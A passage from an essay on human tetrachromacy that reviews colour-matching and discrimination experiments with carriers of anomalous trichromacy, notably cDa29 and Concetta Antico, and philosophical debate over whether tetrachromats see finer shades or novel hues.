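In 1993, Jordan and Mollon tested 43 women, of whom 31 had at least one colour-deficient son and so had to be carriers. Fourteen of these were carriers of simple anomalous trichromacy, the group in which strong tetrachromacy seemed most likely. In the first test, the women looked at bright light for two minutes to temporarily disable their rods, the receptors for dim light. They then tried to match a 590 nm light with a mixture of 546 and 690 nm light, while the 590 nm light and the mixture alternated every two seconds in a large ring. Eight of the fourteen could not find a satisfactory match, and nobody else in the study had this difficulty. One said that the mixture was "simply the wrong kind of orange". Another found it too green at one setting and pink at a slightly different one. The women reported a difference in hue that they could not remove, rather than the blotchiness that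 a coarse patchwork of normal and anomalous retina might have caused.

These refusals are suggestive, but people vary in how strict they are about calling something a match. The second test allowed a sharper prediction. A mixture of 546 and 600 nm light alternated with a mixture of 570 and 690 nm light. The woman controlled the proportions within each mixture, while the apparatus kept the overall brightness constant. In this range an ordinary viewer has only the balance of M and L to equalise, so she can compensate for a change in one control by adjusting the other, and she should find a whole line of matches. Someone with a third independent signal in this range has to equalise two balances with the same two controls, so she should find only one match.

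Most carriers found as wide a range of matches as the controls did. The exception was a woman labelled cDA7, whose settings all fell in one small cluster. (Another carrier, cDA1, produced a similar cluster but completed only three of the seven matches. Confusingly, the 2019 review gives the label cDa1 to the one successful candidate.)

cDA7 was not an ideal candidate. She had not been among the women who refused the first match, though a strong tetrachromat should have refused it. Her cluster also lay well away from the line of normal matches. If she had all the ordinary signals plus one more, any match that satisfied her should have satisfied an ordinary viewer too. Jordan and Mollon recognised that her colour vision could not be of the kind they had originally envisaged. Strictly, they wrote, their results showed only that she behaved as a trichromat in a part of the spectrum where other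 people behave as dichromats. They suggested that a test of telling lights apart, in place of matching them, might reveal more tetrachromats.

### The odd-one-out test

Jordan and Mollon carried out such a test with Samir Deeb and Jenny Bosten. They looked for colour-deficient children through a television feature and a local school, then invited the mothers to take part. They report on 24 carriers of deuteranomaly, 7 carriers of protanomaly, and 12 female and 10 male controls. The groups had average ages between 47 and 53.

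All of them first attempted Rayleigh matches on a clinical instrument called an anomaloscope. The examiner set a series of red–green ratios, and at each one the participant adjusted the brightness and rated the match out of five. Only a five counted as a match. As groups, the carriers did not differ significantly from the controls, but one carrier, cDa29, did not accept any match. The researchers numbered her 29th among the deuteranomaly carriers. She had two deuteranomalous sons and one with normal colour vision, so she must have had one X chromosome of each kind.

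In the main test, 25 of the carriers and all 22 controls watched three flashes of light, each lasting 150 milliseconds, with 300 milliseconds of darkness between them. Two were a pure 590 nm orange, and the other, in a random position, was a mixture of 546 and 670 nm light. The participant pressed a button to indicate which flash was the mixture. The computer varied the proportion of red in the mixture and the brightness of the orange, which gave 90 combinations. After some practice, each participant went through the full set three times, or 270 trials.

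In this design, every answer is right or wrong, so the results don't depend on how strictly a person judges matches. But a person could also answer correctly by using a stray cue. The lens of the eye bends different wavelengths by different amounts, which might have given the mixture slightly coloured edges, so the experimenters covered the edge of the disc with a ring of flickering random colours. They also played white noise through headphones, in case the shutters that controlled the lights made a telltale sound.

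As expected, the controls failed near their usual Rayleigh match, where they also took longer to respond, and nearly all the carriers did the same. cDa29 made no errors at any proportion of red. She responded faster than anyone else, in about 1.2 seconds on average from the start of the first flash, and hardly slowed near the usual match. When she repeated the test two months later, she was just as accurate and about as fast.

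Luck cannot account for this. Even if only ten of the 270 trials had contained three flashes that looked identical to her, she would have guessed all ten correctly only about once in 59,000 attempts. Another type of receptor is also unlikely to have helped her. S cones respond very little even to the 546 nm light, and the flashes were bright enough for the rods to contribute almost nothing. If S cones or rods had helped her, they should have helped other participants as well. The yellow pigment over the centre of the retina is an unlikely explanation too, because it absorbs almost no light at these wavelengths.

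The possibility of a patchwork retina is harder to dismiss. If some areas of cDa29's retina contained only normal cones and others only the anomalous set, she could have spotted one kind of mixture with the first areas and another kind with the second, without having all the signals at any one place. The experimenters asked her whether the disc looked patchy, and she said it did not. That is some evidence against a coarse patchwork, though it rests on one person's answer about flashes that lasted less than a sixth of a second.

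### Painted discs and pigment genes

The researchers also tested whether the additional signal affected how similar colours looked. They painted 15 discs, one set with mixtures of cobalt blue and cadmium yellow and the other with mixtures of ultramarine and yellow oxide. Under an amber lamp, some discs from different sets should look almost identical to a normal trichromat but different to someone with deuteranomaly, a form of colour deficiency, because an L′ cone responds to them differently.

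Each participant rated how different every pair of discs looked, on a scale from 0 to 10. Multidimensional scaling then turned the ratings into a map that placed discs farther apart the more different they looked. The discs should fall along a single line for an ordinary viewer, but the two sets should separate for someone with an L′ signal, adding a second dimension to the map.

| Group | Number tested | Number whose maps showed the additional dimension |
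|---|---|---|
| Controls | 16 | 0 |
| Deuteranomalous sons | 10 | 6 |
| Carriers of deuteranomaly | 9 | 4 |

cDa29 was one of the four carriers. Her normal son did not separate the two sets, while her two deuteranomalous sons did. The second dimension of her map corresponded to the first dimension of theirs. She could therefore make the distinctions that her anomalous sons made as well as those that her normal son made.

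The other three carriers are harder to interpret, since all of them had made errors near the usual match in the odd-one-out test. They may have a usable fourth signal that is too weak to help with brief flashes. Their results may also partly reflect chance, because Jordan and colleagues did not correct for the number of correlations they tested, and they say a stricter analysis would find the additional dimension in fewer carriers. For this test, the researchers chose carriers whose sons accepted only a narrow range of Rayleigh matches, hoping to find well-separated pigments, so four out of nine is not an estimate for carriers in general.

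DNA from cDa29's saliva provided a possible explanation for her performance. She has normal M and L genes and a hybrid gene with its first four segments from M and its last two from L. Laboratory measurements of such pigments suggest peak sensitivities of about 530 nm for M, 545 nm for the hybrid (L′) and 557 nm for L. A second set of measurements gives somewhat higher figures, but the gap between L′ and L is 12 nm in both. That is large for a carrier of deuteranomaly and should make the L′ signal relatively easy to distinguish from the L signal.

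The gap cannot be the whole explanation. Another carrier, cDa50, has the same 12 nm separation and showed the additional dimension with the discs, but she failed to tell some of the lights apart. cDa15 has a separation of 11 nm and did nothing unusual on either test. cDa20 has a separation of only 4 nm, yet her map of the discs had the additional dimension. Jordan and colleagues suggest that the proportions of the cone types and the amount of pigment in each cone also matter. An earlier brightness test had suggested that cDa29's retina contains unusually many cones sensitive to long wavelengths. If she has few M cones, her ordinary L-against-M signal may be weak, and the anomalous signal would have less competition.

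Parts of this account are inferred. Nobody measured the pigments in her eyes or the proportions of her cones, and the peak sensitivities come from her genes and from pigments studied in a laboratory. More importantly, the odd-one-out test covered only a range in which S cones contribute almost nothing. An ordinary viewer has two signals there, and cDa29 behaved as if she had three. She counts as a tetrachromat only if we add the signal from her S cones, which respond to shorter wavelengths. It would be surprising if they did not work normally, but she did not match lights with four adjustable primaries in the 2010 study, as Jameson's definition requires.

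The painted discs do not close this gap, because they were designed to vary in only one way for an ordinary viewer and two ways for someone with the L′ signal. Testing all three of a tetrachromat's chromatic dimensions would require discs that also varied in a third way. The inference to a fourth dimension goes one step beyond what the experiments measured, though it seems reasonable enough to rely on.

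### A commoner variant and the counting of colour bands

The psychologist Kimberly Jameson and her colleagues have looked for tetrachromacy in a much larger group of women. An opsin is a chain of amino acids, and the L opsin has two common versions that differ at position 180. In Caucasian populations, about 62% of L genes code for serine there and 38% for alanine. The serine version's sensitivity peaks at a wavelength 4 to 5 nm longer. A woman who inherits one of each, a variant known as ser180ala, could have two kinds of L cone as well as M and S cones, even if no one in her family has a colour deficiency. Mollon raised this possibility in 1992, though he and Jordan now favour the hybrid genes.

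In a 2001 study, Jameson, Highnote and Wasserman projected a spectrum and asked people to draw lines between the bands of colour they saw. According to Jordan and Mollon, the 23 women with both versions of the gene marked 10 bands on average, compared with 7.6 for other women and 7.3 for men. Jameson and her colleagues took this as evidence of richer colour experience.

Jameson and colleagues later compared the band counts with results on the Farnsworth–Munsell 100-Hue test, in which people arrange 85 coloured caps in order of hue. Of the 39 women they examined, 22 had two versions of the L or M opsin gene. Some of these women made many sorting errors, which would normally suggest poor colour vision, but still marked many bands. Among women whose sorting scores were unusual for their age, those with two versions averaged 10.9 bands and the others 6.9. Without the few women whose scores were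 unusually good, the averages were 10.3 and 6.8. But the groups overlap considerably. Across the whole sample, women with two versions marked between 6 and 16.5 bands, and the others between 6 and 12.5.

Jordan and Mollon doubt that band counts measure colour vision in the relevant sense. They cite Smeulders and colleagues, who found that ordinary trichromats went from seeing 7 bands to 25 or 30 as the number of lines on the spectrum increased. Each line adds an edge, which may make the colours on either side look more distinct. A projected spectrum also varies in brightness, and a woman with an unusual mixture of cones will see that variation differently, so her additional bands might come from brightness alone.

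A more basic difficulty is that a high band count is compatible with three colour dimensions. A spectrum is a single series of lights, and a trichromat could divide it into twenty bands if she distinguished hues finely or counted slight differences as separate bands. The odd-one-out test avoids this problem because a trichromat would fail it however attentive or practised she was.

The genetic test also has limits. Jameson and colleagues acknowledge that it detects both versions of a gene without establishing that they lie on different X chromosomes or that the retina uses both. Five of the 21 men whose genes they analysed also had two versions of the L or M gene, although men have only one X chromosome. Some of the women had answered an advertisement that mentioned colour deficiency in the family, so a few may have been carriers of hybrid genes.

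The small separation between the pigments may also matter. Jordan and Mollon point to models in which anomalous trichromats whose two longer-wavelength cones are only 4 to 5 nm apart can distinguish more colours in natural scenes than dichromats, but fewer than normal trichromats. A small difference between pigments can therefore help distinguish colours, though perhaps not enough to benefit a brain that already has a strong L-against-M signal. In the 2010 study, Jordan and colleagues calculated that the painted discs would separate less than half as far for a woman with ser180ala as for cDa29.

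In reply to the general complaint about method, Jameson and colleagues argue that standard clinical tests compare people with a trichromatic norm and may class a woman who sees more as one who sees less. Jordan and Mollon accept a version of this. In 1993, they imagined a species made up mostly of dichromats, whose doctors tested colour vision by asking people to match white with a mixture of red and blue. The occasional trichromat would never be quite satisfied with the match, and the doctors might well diagnose her as anomalous. This is a reason to design a test that only a tetrachromat can pass, but it does not make the band counts better evidence.

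### The painter Concetta Antico

Concetta Antico, a professional painter, is the best-known person in this research. A laboratory reported in 2012 that she has the ser180ala variant. *The Veridicality of Color* (Jameson, Winkler and colleagues, 2015) compared her with three other women: a painter with ordinary colour vision, a woman with two versions of the L gene but no training in art, and a woman with neither.

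The researchers tested brightness instead of hue. They showed each woman a rapid sequence of still patterns that seemed to move left or right depending on whether a coloured patch looked brighter or darker than a grey one. When the two looked equally bright, the direction became ambiguous. Each woman judged the direction about 7,000 times, covering 20 colours against grey and coloured backgrounds. The researchers chose the coloured background to stimulate the additional cone they believed Antico had.

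Antico's settings differed from those of the other women, most clearly for reddish colours, against the coloured background and in dimmer light. Jameson and colleagues concluded that her genes and artistic training together caused the difference. Four women cannot support that conclusion, because only one woman had each combination of genes and training, and anything else unusual about Antico could have produced the same pattern. The comparison with the other woman who had two versions of the L gene was also uneven, since the background suited Antico's presumed pigment but not the other woman's.

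Using brightness creates a further problem. Jameson and colleagues list the ratio of L to M cones and the peak sensitivities of the pigments among the things that affect such settings, so a trichromat with an unusual ratio could also give unusual results. They chose brightness partly because computer screens mix all their colours from three lights. Two different mixtures of those lights will normally produce different signals in a trichromat's cones, so a screen cannot show the pairs of metamers that would reveal a fourth signal. Measuring brightness makes the screen usable, but the result is then only weak evidence about the number of colour dimensions. The study also could not confirm that Antico's retina contains the additional cones.

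Antico's paintings do not establish whether she is a functional tetrachromat. Jordan and Mollon ask how a tetrachromatic painter who used her paints faithfully could convey the additional richness to people who lack her colour vision. A trichromat looking at the canvas has only three cone signals. Vivid or unexpected colours might reflect what Antico sees, but they might equally reflect her training or taste. The odd-one-out test with spectral lights would be a much more direct way to find out.

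### How many tetrachromats there might be

The two hypotheses lead to very different numbers. If the ser180ala variant is enough, the number depends on how many women inherit one serine and one alanine version. In a Caucasian population, the chance of inheriting two serine versions is 0.62 × 0.62, and the chance of two alanine versions is 0.38 × 0.38. These add up to about 0.53, so about 47% of women have one of each.

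For the hybrid genes, Jordan and Mollon used census data to estimate that 3.9 million women in the United Kingdom are carriers. They expect only 48,585 of these carriers to have the favourable 12 nm separation. If carriers make up about 12% of women, that is roughly one woman in 670. The first estimate is about 300 times as large.

The two figures differ mostly because they count different groups. The first counts women with a common variant that separates two pigments slightly, and the second counts women with a rare combination that separates them well. Neither figure is a count of functional tetrachromats. cDa50 would belong to the second group, but she failed the odd-one-out test, and some women with a smaller separation might pass it if the proportions of their cones were favourable. The figure of 48,585 is falsely precise, and little is known about how pigments give rise to colour vision.

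The experiments do not provide a reliable rate either, because only one of the 25 carriers who took the odd-one-out test passed it, and a rate based on a single success could easily be several times too high or too low. Recruitment may also have missed the best candidates. Families are more likely to notice a son's colour deficiency when it is severe, and severe deficiency tends to go with pigments that are close together. Men with well-separated pigments can pass ordinary clinical tests and may never learn that they are anomalous. Jordan and Mollon think the daughters of these men are the most likely tetrachromats, and a search that starts from colour-deficient boys will tend to overlook them.

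More recent reviews remain cautious. *Cone Opsins and Inherited Retinal Disease* says that having two kinds of L cone can lead to tetrachromacy "in theory". *What we can learn from nature to restore human vision* notes that most carriers do not have four-dimensional colour vision and suggests that the cortex probably fails to use the extra signal as a separate dimension. That is a reasonable guess, but the signal might also be too weak by the time it leaves the retina.

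In 2019, Jordan and Mollon wrote that the field lacked a suitable screening test for the general population. They recommended testing women regardless of family history, with an anomaloscope or something similar. Women who refused every match could then take the odd-one-out test, as cDa29 did. This screening would also reach women with the ser180ala variant, and if that variant is enough for a fourth colour dimension, a large share of them should pass.

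## Whether tetrachromats see finer shades or a new hue

cDa29 told a pure orange light apart from every red–green mixture in the test, and she did it faster than anyone else in the study. The experimenters recorded which button she pressed, which leaves open what the difference looked like to her. On one hypothesis, she sees finer shades of familiar colours. Two orange paints that look identical to a trichromat might look slightly different to her, one of them a little yellower. On the other hypothesis, she sees at least one novel hue. If she sees only finer shades, picturing her colours is much the same task as picturing Hume's missing blue. If she sees a novel hue, a trichromat has no neighbouring shades to work from.

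The philosopher C. L. Hardin leans towards the view that tetrachromats see finer shades. In *Color for Philosophers* he imagined a "visual superwoman" with a third chromatic opponent channel, who uses ordinary colour words with ease and pities everyone else's eyesight. In 2014, after seeing the results for cDa29, he wrote that cDa29 was probably not such a woman, and regretted that nobody had asked her about the quality of her experience. Newall (2025), in *What is it like to be a tetrachromat?*, quotes both passages and argues that cDa29 does see a novel hue.

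Newall also thinks that Gabriele Jordan, who led the 2010 study, shares his view. She told a reporter that she "would love to see" what cDa29 sees, and Newall thinks that finer shades of orange would hardly deserve such curiosity. Her remark is weak evidence for his reading. Newall also attributes to Jordan a sentence saying that cDa29 cannot describe how her colour vision differs from ours, but in Discover's *The Humans With Super Human Vision* that sentence is the reporter's own. The same article describes something closer to Hardin's view, in which each familiar hue splits into a hundred subtler shades. It assumes a hundred levels for each cone type, which gives a million colours for a trichromat and a hundred million for a tetrachromat. This calculation treats the cone types as independent, although their sensitivities overlap. Even a correct total would not show whether the additional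 colours were finer shades or new hues.

Some of the disagreement is about what "novel colour" means. Macpherson defines it broadly enough to include an unusually fine shade of orange, while Newall reserves it for elementary colours that trichromats can neither see nor imagine. Macpherson can therefore find it overwhelmingly plausible that tetrachromats see novel colours without agreeing with Newall.

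She also divides the possibilities differently. One is that trichromats see a subset of the tetrachromat's colours. The other extends Alex Byrne and David Hilbert's account of colour blindness, on which different kinds of viewer see colours more or less specifically. Where a trichromat sees lime green, yellow or orange, a red–green dichromat sees only something yellowish. This second possibility differs from the finer-shades hypothesis, though Newall presents it as the same. Lime green and orange are both specific forms of yellowish, and they look very different to a trichromat. If a tetrachromat sees more specific forms of orange in this sense, those forms could look just as different from each other.

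### Newall's argument from the failed match

Newall's main argument uses the lights from the 2010 study. Set out in steps, it runs as follows:

1. As the proportions of red and green light change, the mixtures produce a continuous series of sensations, from red through orange and yellow to green.
2. cDa29 cannot match the pure orange light to any of the mixtures.
3. The series has no gaps into which another orange could fit.
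4. Her sensation of the orange light therefore lies outside the series.
5. That sensation must therefore include a novel hue, laid over the familiar orange.

The second step goes slightly beyond the data. Jordan and colleagues used ten proportions of red to green in the odd-one-out test, so a match could lie between two of them. But a near-match should have slowed cDa29 down, and her response times were roughly even across the range. She had also rejected every setting on the anomaloscope as a match.

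Newall's argument needs cDa29 to have refused every match, because seeing a difference that most people miss is not enough. Bosten, Robinson and colleagues (2005), in *Multidimensional scaling reveals a color dimension unique to 'color-deficient' observers*, reported that men with deuteranomaly have a dimension of colour that normal viewers lack. They can tell apart some surfaces that are metamers for everyone else, because they compare L cones with L′ cones instead of with M cones. These men have three cone types, and the result does not require a novel hue, since their unusual comparison could produce ordinary reds and greens in unusual places. They also find a Rayleigh match, though at different proportions from normal viewers.

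Newall is right that more finely spaced oranges along the red–green series cannot explain cDa29's result, so the third step counts against one version of the finer-shades hypothesis. If her orange lay between two members of that series, some mixture would produce it, whether or not a trichromat could tell that mixture from its neighbours.

The problem is the move from the fourth step to the fifth. The series is a line through a three-dimensional colour space, and most familiar colours, such as a paler or slightly bluish orange, lie off that line. Ordinary trichromats face the same situation elsewhere in the spectrum. Someone who tries to match a pure blue-green light with a mixture of blue and green lights will find every mixture too pale, and can get a match only by adding a little red to the blue-green light. Because the pure light is simply more saturated than the mixtures, nobody concludes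 that it has a new hue.

The Rayleigh match works for ordinary viewers because the pure lights from green to red fall almost on a straight line in the chromatic plane, and mixtures of the two end lights fall on the same line. In their 1993 paper, Jordan and Mollon sketched how an additional pigment might bend that line into a curve. Mixtures would still lie on a straight line between the two ends, so they would miss the pure lights along the curve. Jordan and Mollon drew the sketch to explain why a tetrachromat should find only one match in a particular test, but it also suggests how the mismatch could look to a tetrachromat. In an ordinary chromatic plane, a mixture that cuts across such a bend looks like a paler version of the pure light.

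A difference in brightness does not explain the result, because the experimenters varied the brightness of the orange light and cDa29 still made no errors. But they did not vary saturation in the same way. Newall adds that cDa29 answered too quickly to be relying on a subtle difference, and infers that she was using a colour category that trichromats lack. Her speed suggests that the difference was obvious to her, but trichromats can also tell pink from red at a glance.

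### The argument from dimension

A better argument relies on the number of dimensions instead of a single failed match. Suppose a woman has four independent cone signals and uses all of them, and every colour she sees already has a place in the trichromat's three-dimensional space. If different signals always look different to her, and small changes in the signals make only small changes in how things look, there must be a continuous one-to-one map from a four-dimensional region into a three-dimensional one. A theorem that the Dutch mathematician L. E. J. Brouwer proved early in the twentieth century implies that no such map exists.

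The general proof is difficult, but a simpler case shows the idea. Suppose the colours in a patch vary in two ways, hue and lightness, and each has its own number, with similar colours getting nearby numbers. If we remove a colour whose number falls in the middle, say 5, we can still change gradually from any remaining colour to any other by going round the hole. But to get from a colour numbered below 5 to one numbered above it without a jump, the numbers would have to pass through 5, which no remaining colour has. So the numbers must jump somewhere during a gradual change of colour.

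The same argument rules out the possibility that the fourth signal changes only saturation. Suppose the signal only made an orange look paler. Adding white light also makes an orange paler, so the right amount of white would cancel the effect. The woman would then accept a match between lights that affected her cones differently, and her color vision would have only three dimensions.

An experimenter could check this with cDa29 by letting her add blue light to either the orange light or the mixture. If the difference she sees is one of paleness or tint within the ordinary space, some amount of blue should remove it. If she still rejected every match, the difference would lie outside that space. Nobody has reported such a test, and the painted discs are not a substitute for one. For cDa29, the argument therefore still depends on the inference that her S cones work normally.

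A defender of the finer-shades hypothesis can object that the theorem concerns continuous ranges, while a real viewer distinguishes only a finite number of colours. With the magazine's round figure of a hundred steps in each of four dimensions, a tetrachromat can distinguish a hundred million colours. Three dimensions can hold that many if each has 465 steps instead of 100, so the hypothesis is mathematically possible.

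The drawback is that distance no longer matches similarity. Imagine a ten-by-ten grid of colours, numbered from 0 to 99 row by row and then placed in a line in that order. Colours 39 and 40 are now neighbours, although they were at opposite ends of their rows. Colours 35 and 45 were neighbours in the grid but are now ten places apart. A better order would help only a little. In any order, the first and last colours are 99 places apart in the line but at most 18 steps apart in the grid, so a shortest path between them through the grid must include at least one step that jumps six or more places in the line.

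Fitting four dimensions into three has a similar effect. Some colours that are very different in the tetrachromat's signals would look almost alike, or a tiny change in the signals would produce a noticeable jump in the colour she sees. cDa29's judgements of the discs count somewhat against this. The second dimension of her similarity judgements followed the signal that Jordan and colleagues had calculated for an L′ cone, with a rank correlation of 0.83. Her sense of similarity therefore seems to vary in an orderly way with the additional signal, though fifteen discs are too few to show that it does so across all colours.

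"Finer shades" would also be a fair everyday description if the new dimension were short. If a tetrachromat could distinguish only two or three steps along it, each familiar orange would split into two or three very similar variants, though none would be redder, yellower, paler or darker than another. How far apart the ends of the new dimension look may matter as much as whether it exists, and cDa29's speed is slight evidence that they do not look very close.

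### Whether a new dimension needs a new elementary hue

Newall argues that tetrachromacy would add new hues, not only another way for colours to differ. In his view, a useful fourth cone must feed at least one new opponent channel, and each chromatic channel codes a pair of elementary hues. If so, cDa29 should see at least one elementary hue that trichromats lack, and probably two. Looking at a rainbow, she would see another band where most people see only orange. He compares this with the difference between dichromats and trichromats. On the usual account, a red–green dichromat sees the spectrum in blues, yellows and greys, and a trichromat sees red and green as well.

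In this argument, the number of hues depends on the number of channels, and Newall mentions in a note that a fourth cone could support three new channels instead of one. A bigger problem is that the known channels do not produce even the four familiar elementary hues. Newall accepts that this is true of the early opponent cells, but still holds that opponent channels determine which hues are elementary.

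A new colour dimension could also involve only familiar elementary hues. In an ordinary viewer, signals for red and green seem to cancel, so a balanced mixture of red and green light looks yellow. If a tetrachromat's signals did not fully cancel, the mixture might look both reddish and greenish to her, while the pure light looked plain yellow or orange. That would add a dimension, because ordinary colour space contains no reddish greens.

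The new dimension might also resemble gloss, lustre or glow rather than hue. An additional signal might, for example, make some oranges seem to have a faint sheen. Macpherson considers the suggestion that tetrachromats see additional qualities that are not colours, and replies that a quality which covers a surface and varies as colours do is a colour. Her reply applies only if the new quality behaves that way, and she recommends collecting detailed descriptions from tetrachromats to find out.

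It is also possible that no hue is elementary. A tetrachromat would then see novel hues that are neither between nor beyond any familiar ones, but these hues would not be elementary. The argument from dimension is consistent with all of these possibilities, including Newall's. It gives good reason to think that a functional tetrachromat sees differences that a trichromat could not place in her own colour space, but it provides little evidence about how many unmixed hues there are.

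### What the women say

Jordan and Mollon asked the women who refused the first match in 1993 what was wrong with it. Besides the woman who called it the wrong kind of orange, one wanted to add more orange to the mixture, not more red. Another said it needed more yellow, but it looked rather pink when she added red.

Newall finds these remarks hard to explain if the women saw only ordinary colours. On Hering's account, orange is a reddish yellow, so anyone who wants a yellow to be more orange should add red. The women could do this with their joystick, which offered every proportion of red to green. If they saw only ordinary colours, several adults must have misunderstood simple colour words. Newall thinks it more likely that they had learned "orange" and "yellow" from fruit, paint and rainbows, in which they see the novel hue, and that they noticed its absence from the mixture.

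The explanation is ingenious, but part of its physiology looks wrong. Newall says the fourth cone responds most strongly to light near orange and yellow, whereas the best estimate of the peak for cDa29's L′ pigment is about 545 nm, almost exactly the wavelength of the green light in the mixture. His everyday examples are also less clear than he suggests, because yellow fruit and paint usually reflect a broad band of light from green to red.

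A woman who says that the mixture turns pink may just be describing a familiar difference in saturation or tint, since pink is a pale or slightly bluish red. If the mixture looked washed out to her, it would make sense to ask for more orange rather than more red.

There is also some doubt that these women were functional tetrachromats. Jordan and Mollon quoted four of them, none of whom was one of the two carriers with unusual results in the ratio-matching test that followed. cDA7, the one candidate to emerge from that study, had accepted the first match. Newall replies in effect that the tests were too strict and missed women with a weaker form of the ability. That may be so, but then the quoted women's remarks are evidence about tetrachromat experience only if we already believe they were tetrachromats.

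The women best known from popular reports describe their experience in ordinary colour words. Concetta Antico says she sees lilacs, lavenders, violets and emeralds where other people see grey. Maureen Seaberg, a writer and photographer with a genetic variant that could give her a fourth cone type, reports seeing forty shades of green in one blade of grass. A participant in the 1993 study, whom newspapers called Mrs M, sees ten bands in a rainbow. Antico also believes that her painting students can learn to see what she sees by looking more closely. They could not do this if she were describing a hue that their eyes cannot produce.

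Newall admits that these accounts at first suggest finer shades, but he thinks a novel hue explains them better. If every green could also contain any of ten degrees of a novel hue, Seaberg would see ten times as many greens as other people. He adds that it would be a strange coincidence if Jordan's and Jameson's groups had found two different kinds of tetrachromat with the same genetic tests. But cDa29 has a hybrid gene while Antico has the ser180ala variant, and no test has yet shown that Antico is a functional tetrachromat, which weakens this point.

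The three women also complain that clothes that match for other people do not match for them, and Seaberg describes some combinations as "clashing horribly". Newall thinks two slightly different reds would look awkward together but would not clash, so the women must be seeing strong colours that others miss. But a trichromat whose cones differ a little from the average could have the same complaint, because some dyes that match for most people will not match for her.

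This also affects Newall's claim that no known physiology supports finer shades. He argues that a weak tetrachromat, whose four cone types feed only three channels, would tell colours apart no better than a trichromat, because she accepts trichromatic matches. But her matches may differ from other people's, so she could notice mismatches that they overlook, and overlook some that they notice, without a fourth dimension of colour or a novel hue.

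Seaberg and Antico may therefore be describing familiar colours, seen with unusual attention or with slightly unusual cones. However, their use of ordinary colour words is not strong evidence against Newall, because both hypotheses predict it. A child who sees a novel hue in orange objects will still learn to call it orange, because everyone around her calls those objects orange. According to Newall, Jordan reports that cDa29 had no idea that her vision was unusual.

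Questions about how colours are related would be more useful. An interviewer could ask cDa29 how much red, yellow, green and blue she sees in the pure orange light and in the mixture, and whether these account for everything she sees. They should not if she sees a novel elementary hue, but they should if the lights differ only in saturation. She might still count the novel hue as part of the yellow out of habit, so the interviewer would also need to ask whether some yellows contained an element that others lacked. Jordan and colleagues reported no such questions, and Newall believes that cDa29 has since declined to be interviewed.

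### Why a painting cannot settle it

Antico says that she paints exactly what she sees, but that cannot explain why her pictures look unusual to other people. Newall points out that a faithful copy would look like an ordinary, realistic picture to a trichromat, who lacks the fourth signal, whether Antico sees finer shades or a novel hue.

Newall offers two explanations for the colours in Antico's paintings. One is that they belong to the tradition of the Impressionists, who painted shadows blue and streaked an object's colour with its complement. The other, which comes from Jameson's group, is that Antico exaggerates colour differences so that trichromats, who would otherwise miss them, can see them. Newall finds the second explanation attractive for *A Tetrachromat Moon* (2014), which shows a full moon in a halo with a brownish outer ring and a pale blue zone inside it. The halo is a real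 effect that few people notice. But Newall warns that Antico may have worked from a photograph, in which such colours are easier to see.

If she does exaggerate, the paintings could show where she sees a difference but not what it looks like. A streak of lilac might stand for a novel hue or for a grey very slightly more lilac than its neighbour. The number of bands in a painted rainbow is similarly ambiguous. Newall speculates that the painter Evelyn De Morgan (1855–1919) was a tetrachromat because she gave rainbows and auras unusually complex banding. But a painter with three cone types could also add bands because she divided the spectrum finely or liked the effect.

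### If all her colours differ from ours

Both hypotheses assume that a tetrachromat shares most of her colours with everyone else. Newall mentions a third possibility, that all of her colours are novel. This would follow from a view he quotes from Fleming and Shea, that the character of each experience depends on the structure of the whole space of qualities. If red looks as it does partly because of its relations to every other colour, adding a dimension changes red too. Newall says that all of her colours could also be novel if a new channel altered how the existing ones worked. He leaves these ideas aside because he needs only one novel colour for his conclusion.

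How much would change depends on which relations between colours count. A trichromat's colour space might be a slice of the tetrachromat's larger space, with the relations among familiar colours unchanged, so that red is still closer to orange than to blue. Her red could then be the same as ours if only those relations matter, but if relations to every colour in the space matter, no colour would be exactly the same. Macpherson's second possibility has a similar consequence, because a viewer who sees every colour more specifically never sees exactly the colour that a less discriminating viewer sees.

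The strict version is hard to accept because people's colour spaces already vary. If two trichromats differed even slightly in which colours they could tell apart, they would have no colour experience in common. A milder version, on which small differences in structure make small differences to each quality, seems more believable. A tetrachromat's blue might then differ slightly from ours, while her orange, where the fourth cone contributes most, might differ a lot.

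Under the strict version, a trichromat trying to picture a tetrachromat's world would be missing more than an extra band in the rainbow. She would not know exactly how even the sky looked to the tetrachromat. Their testimony could not reveal the difference, since both women would call the sky blue and agree about which familiar colours it resembled.

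## Reddish green and olo: new colours shown to ordinary eyes

A trichromat and a tetrachromat cannot find out by talking whether their blues look alike, but someone who sees both the familiar colours and a new one can compare them herself and say whether she could have pictured the new one beforehand. Researchers have tried to show ordinary trichromats new colours by holding an image still on the retina, tiring the eye with one colour before showing it another, and aiming a laser at individual cones. Each method is meant to produce activity in the visual system that everyday seeing does not, using only the cone types the person already has.

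### Red and green held still on the retina

The eye constantly makes small movements. If an apparatus moves an image along with the eye, so that it stays on the same cones, the image fades within seconds and the brain fills in the region from its surroundings. In an experiment that Macpherson describes, the psychologist John Krauskopf kept a green disc fixed on the retina in this way, inside an orange area that was free to move across it. The disc faded, and observers saw plain orange.

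In *On seeing reddish green and yellowish blue*, Crane and Piantanida (1983) showed observers a red vertical stripe touching a green one. An eye tracker kept the border between the stripes still on the retina, but not the black strips that covered their outer edges. When the border faded, the brain had two colours from which to fill in the region, red on one side and green on the other.

Some observers then saw a fine array of red and green dots, and some saw islands of one colour on the other. Others saw a single colour that they said was new to them. Several called it a reddish green, while others, including an artist with a large colour vocabulary, recognised it as a colour but could not name or describe it. The colour looked redder towards the red side and greener towards the green. Blue and yellow stripes gave corresponding results. According to Hering's account, nobody should see such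 mixtures. Crane and Piantanida suggested that his rule applies only to signals arriving from the retina and not to filling-in, which they thought happens in the cortex.

In *Perception of forbidden colors in retinally stabilized equiluminant images*, Billock, Gleason and Tsou (2001) suspected that brightness explained why only some people had seen the mixture. A red and a green that are equally bright for one person may not be for another, and a difference in brightness could stop the border from fading completely. They therefore made the two colours equally bright for each observer. Seven people took part, including two of the three researchers. Six were professional vision scientists and one was a doctoral student in the field.

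| What observers reported with equally bright colours | Number out of 7 |
|---|---|
| A gradient from red to green with a wide middle region that seemed both | 5 |
| A uniform mixture, as clearly red and green as purple is red and blue | 4 |
| One colour seen through the other, as if at a different depth | 4 |
| The two colours suddenly changing sides | 4 |
| A sudden switch to blackness or to no visual sensation at all | 6 |

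The numbers overlap because one person could report several effects. When the green was much brighter than the red, observers usually saw speckles and seldom saw mixtures.

Some of these reports are better evidence for a new colour than others. A person who sees red through green sees two colours in the same direction, which is odd but does not require seeing a reddish green. The uniform mixture, which four people reported, is the clearest case.

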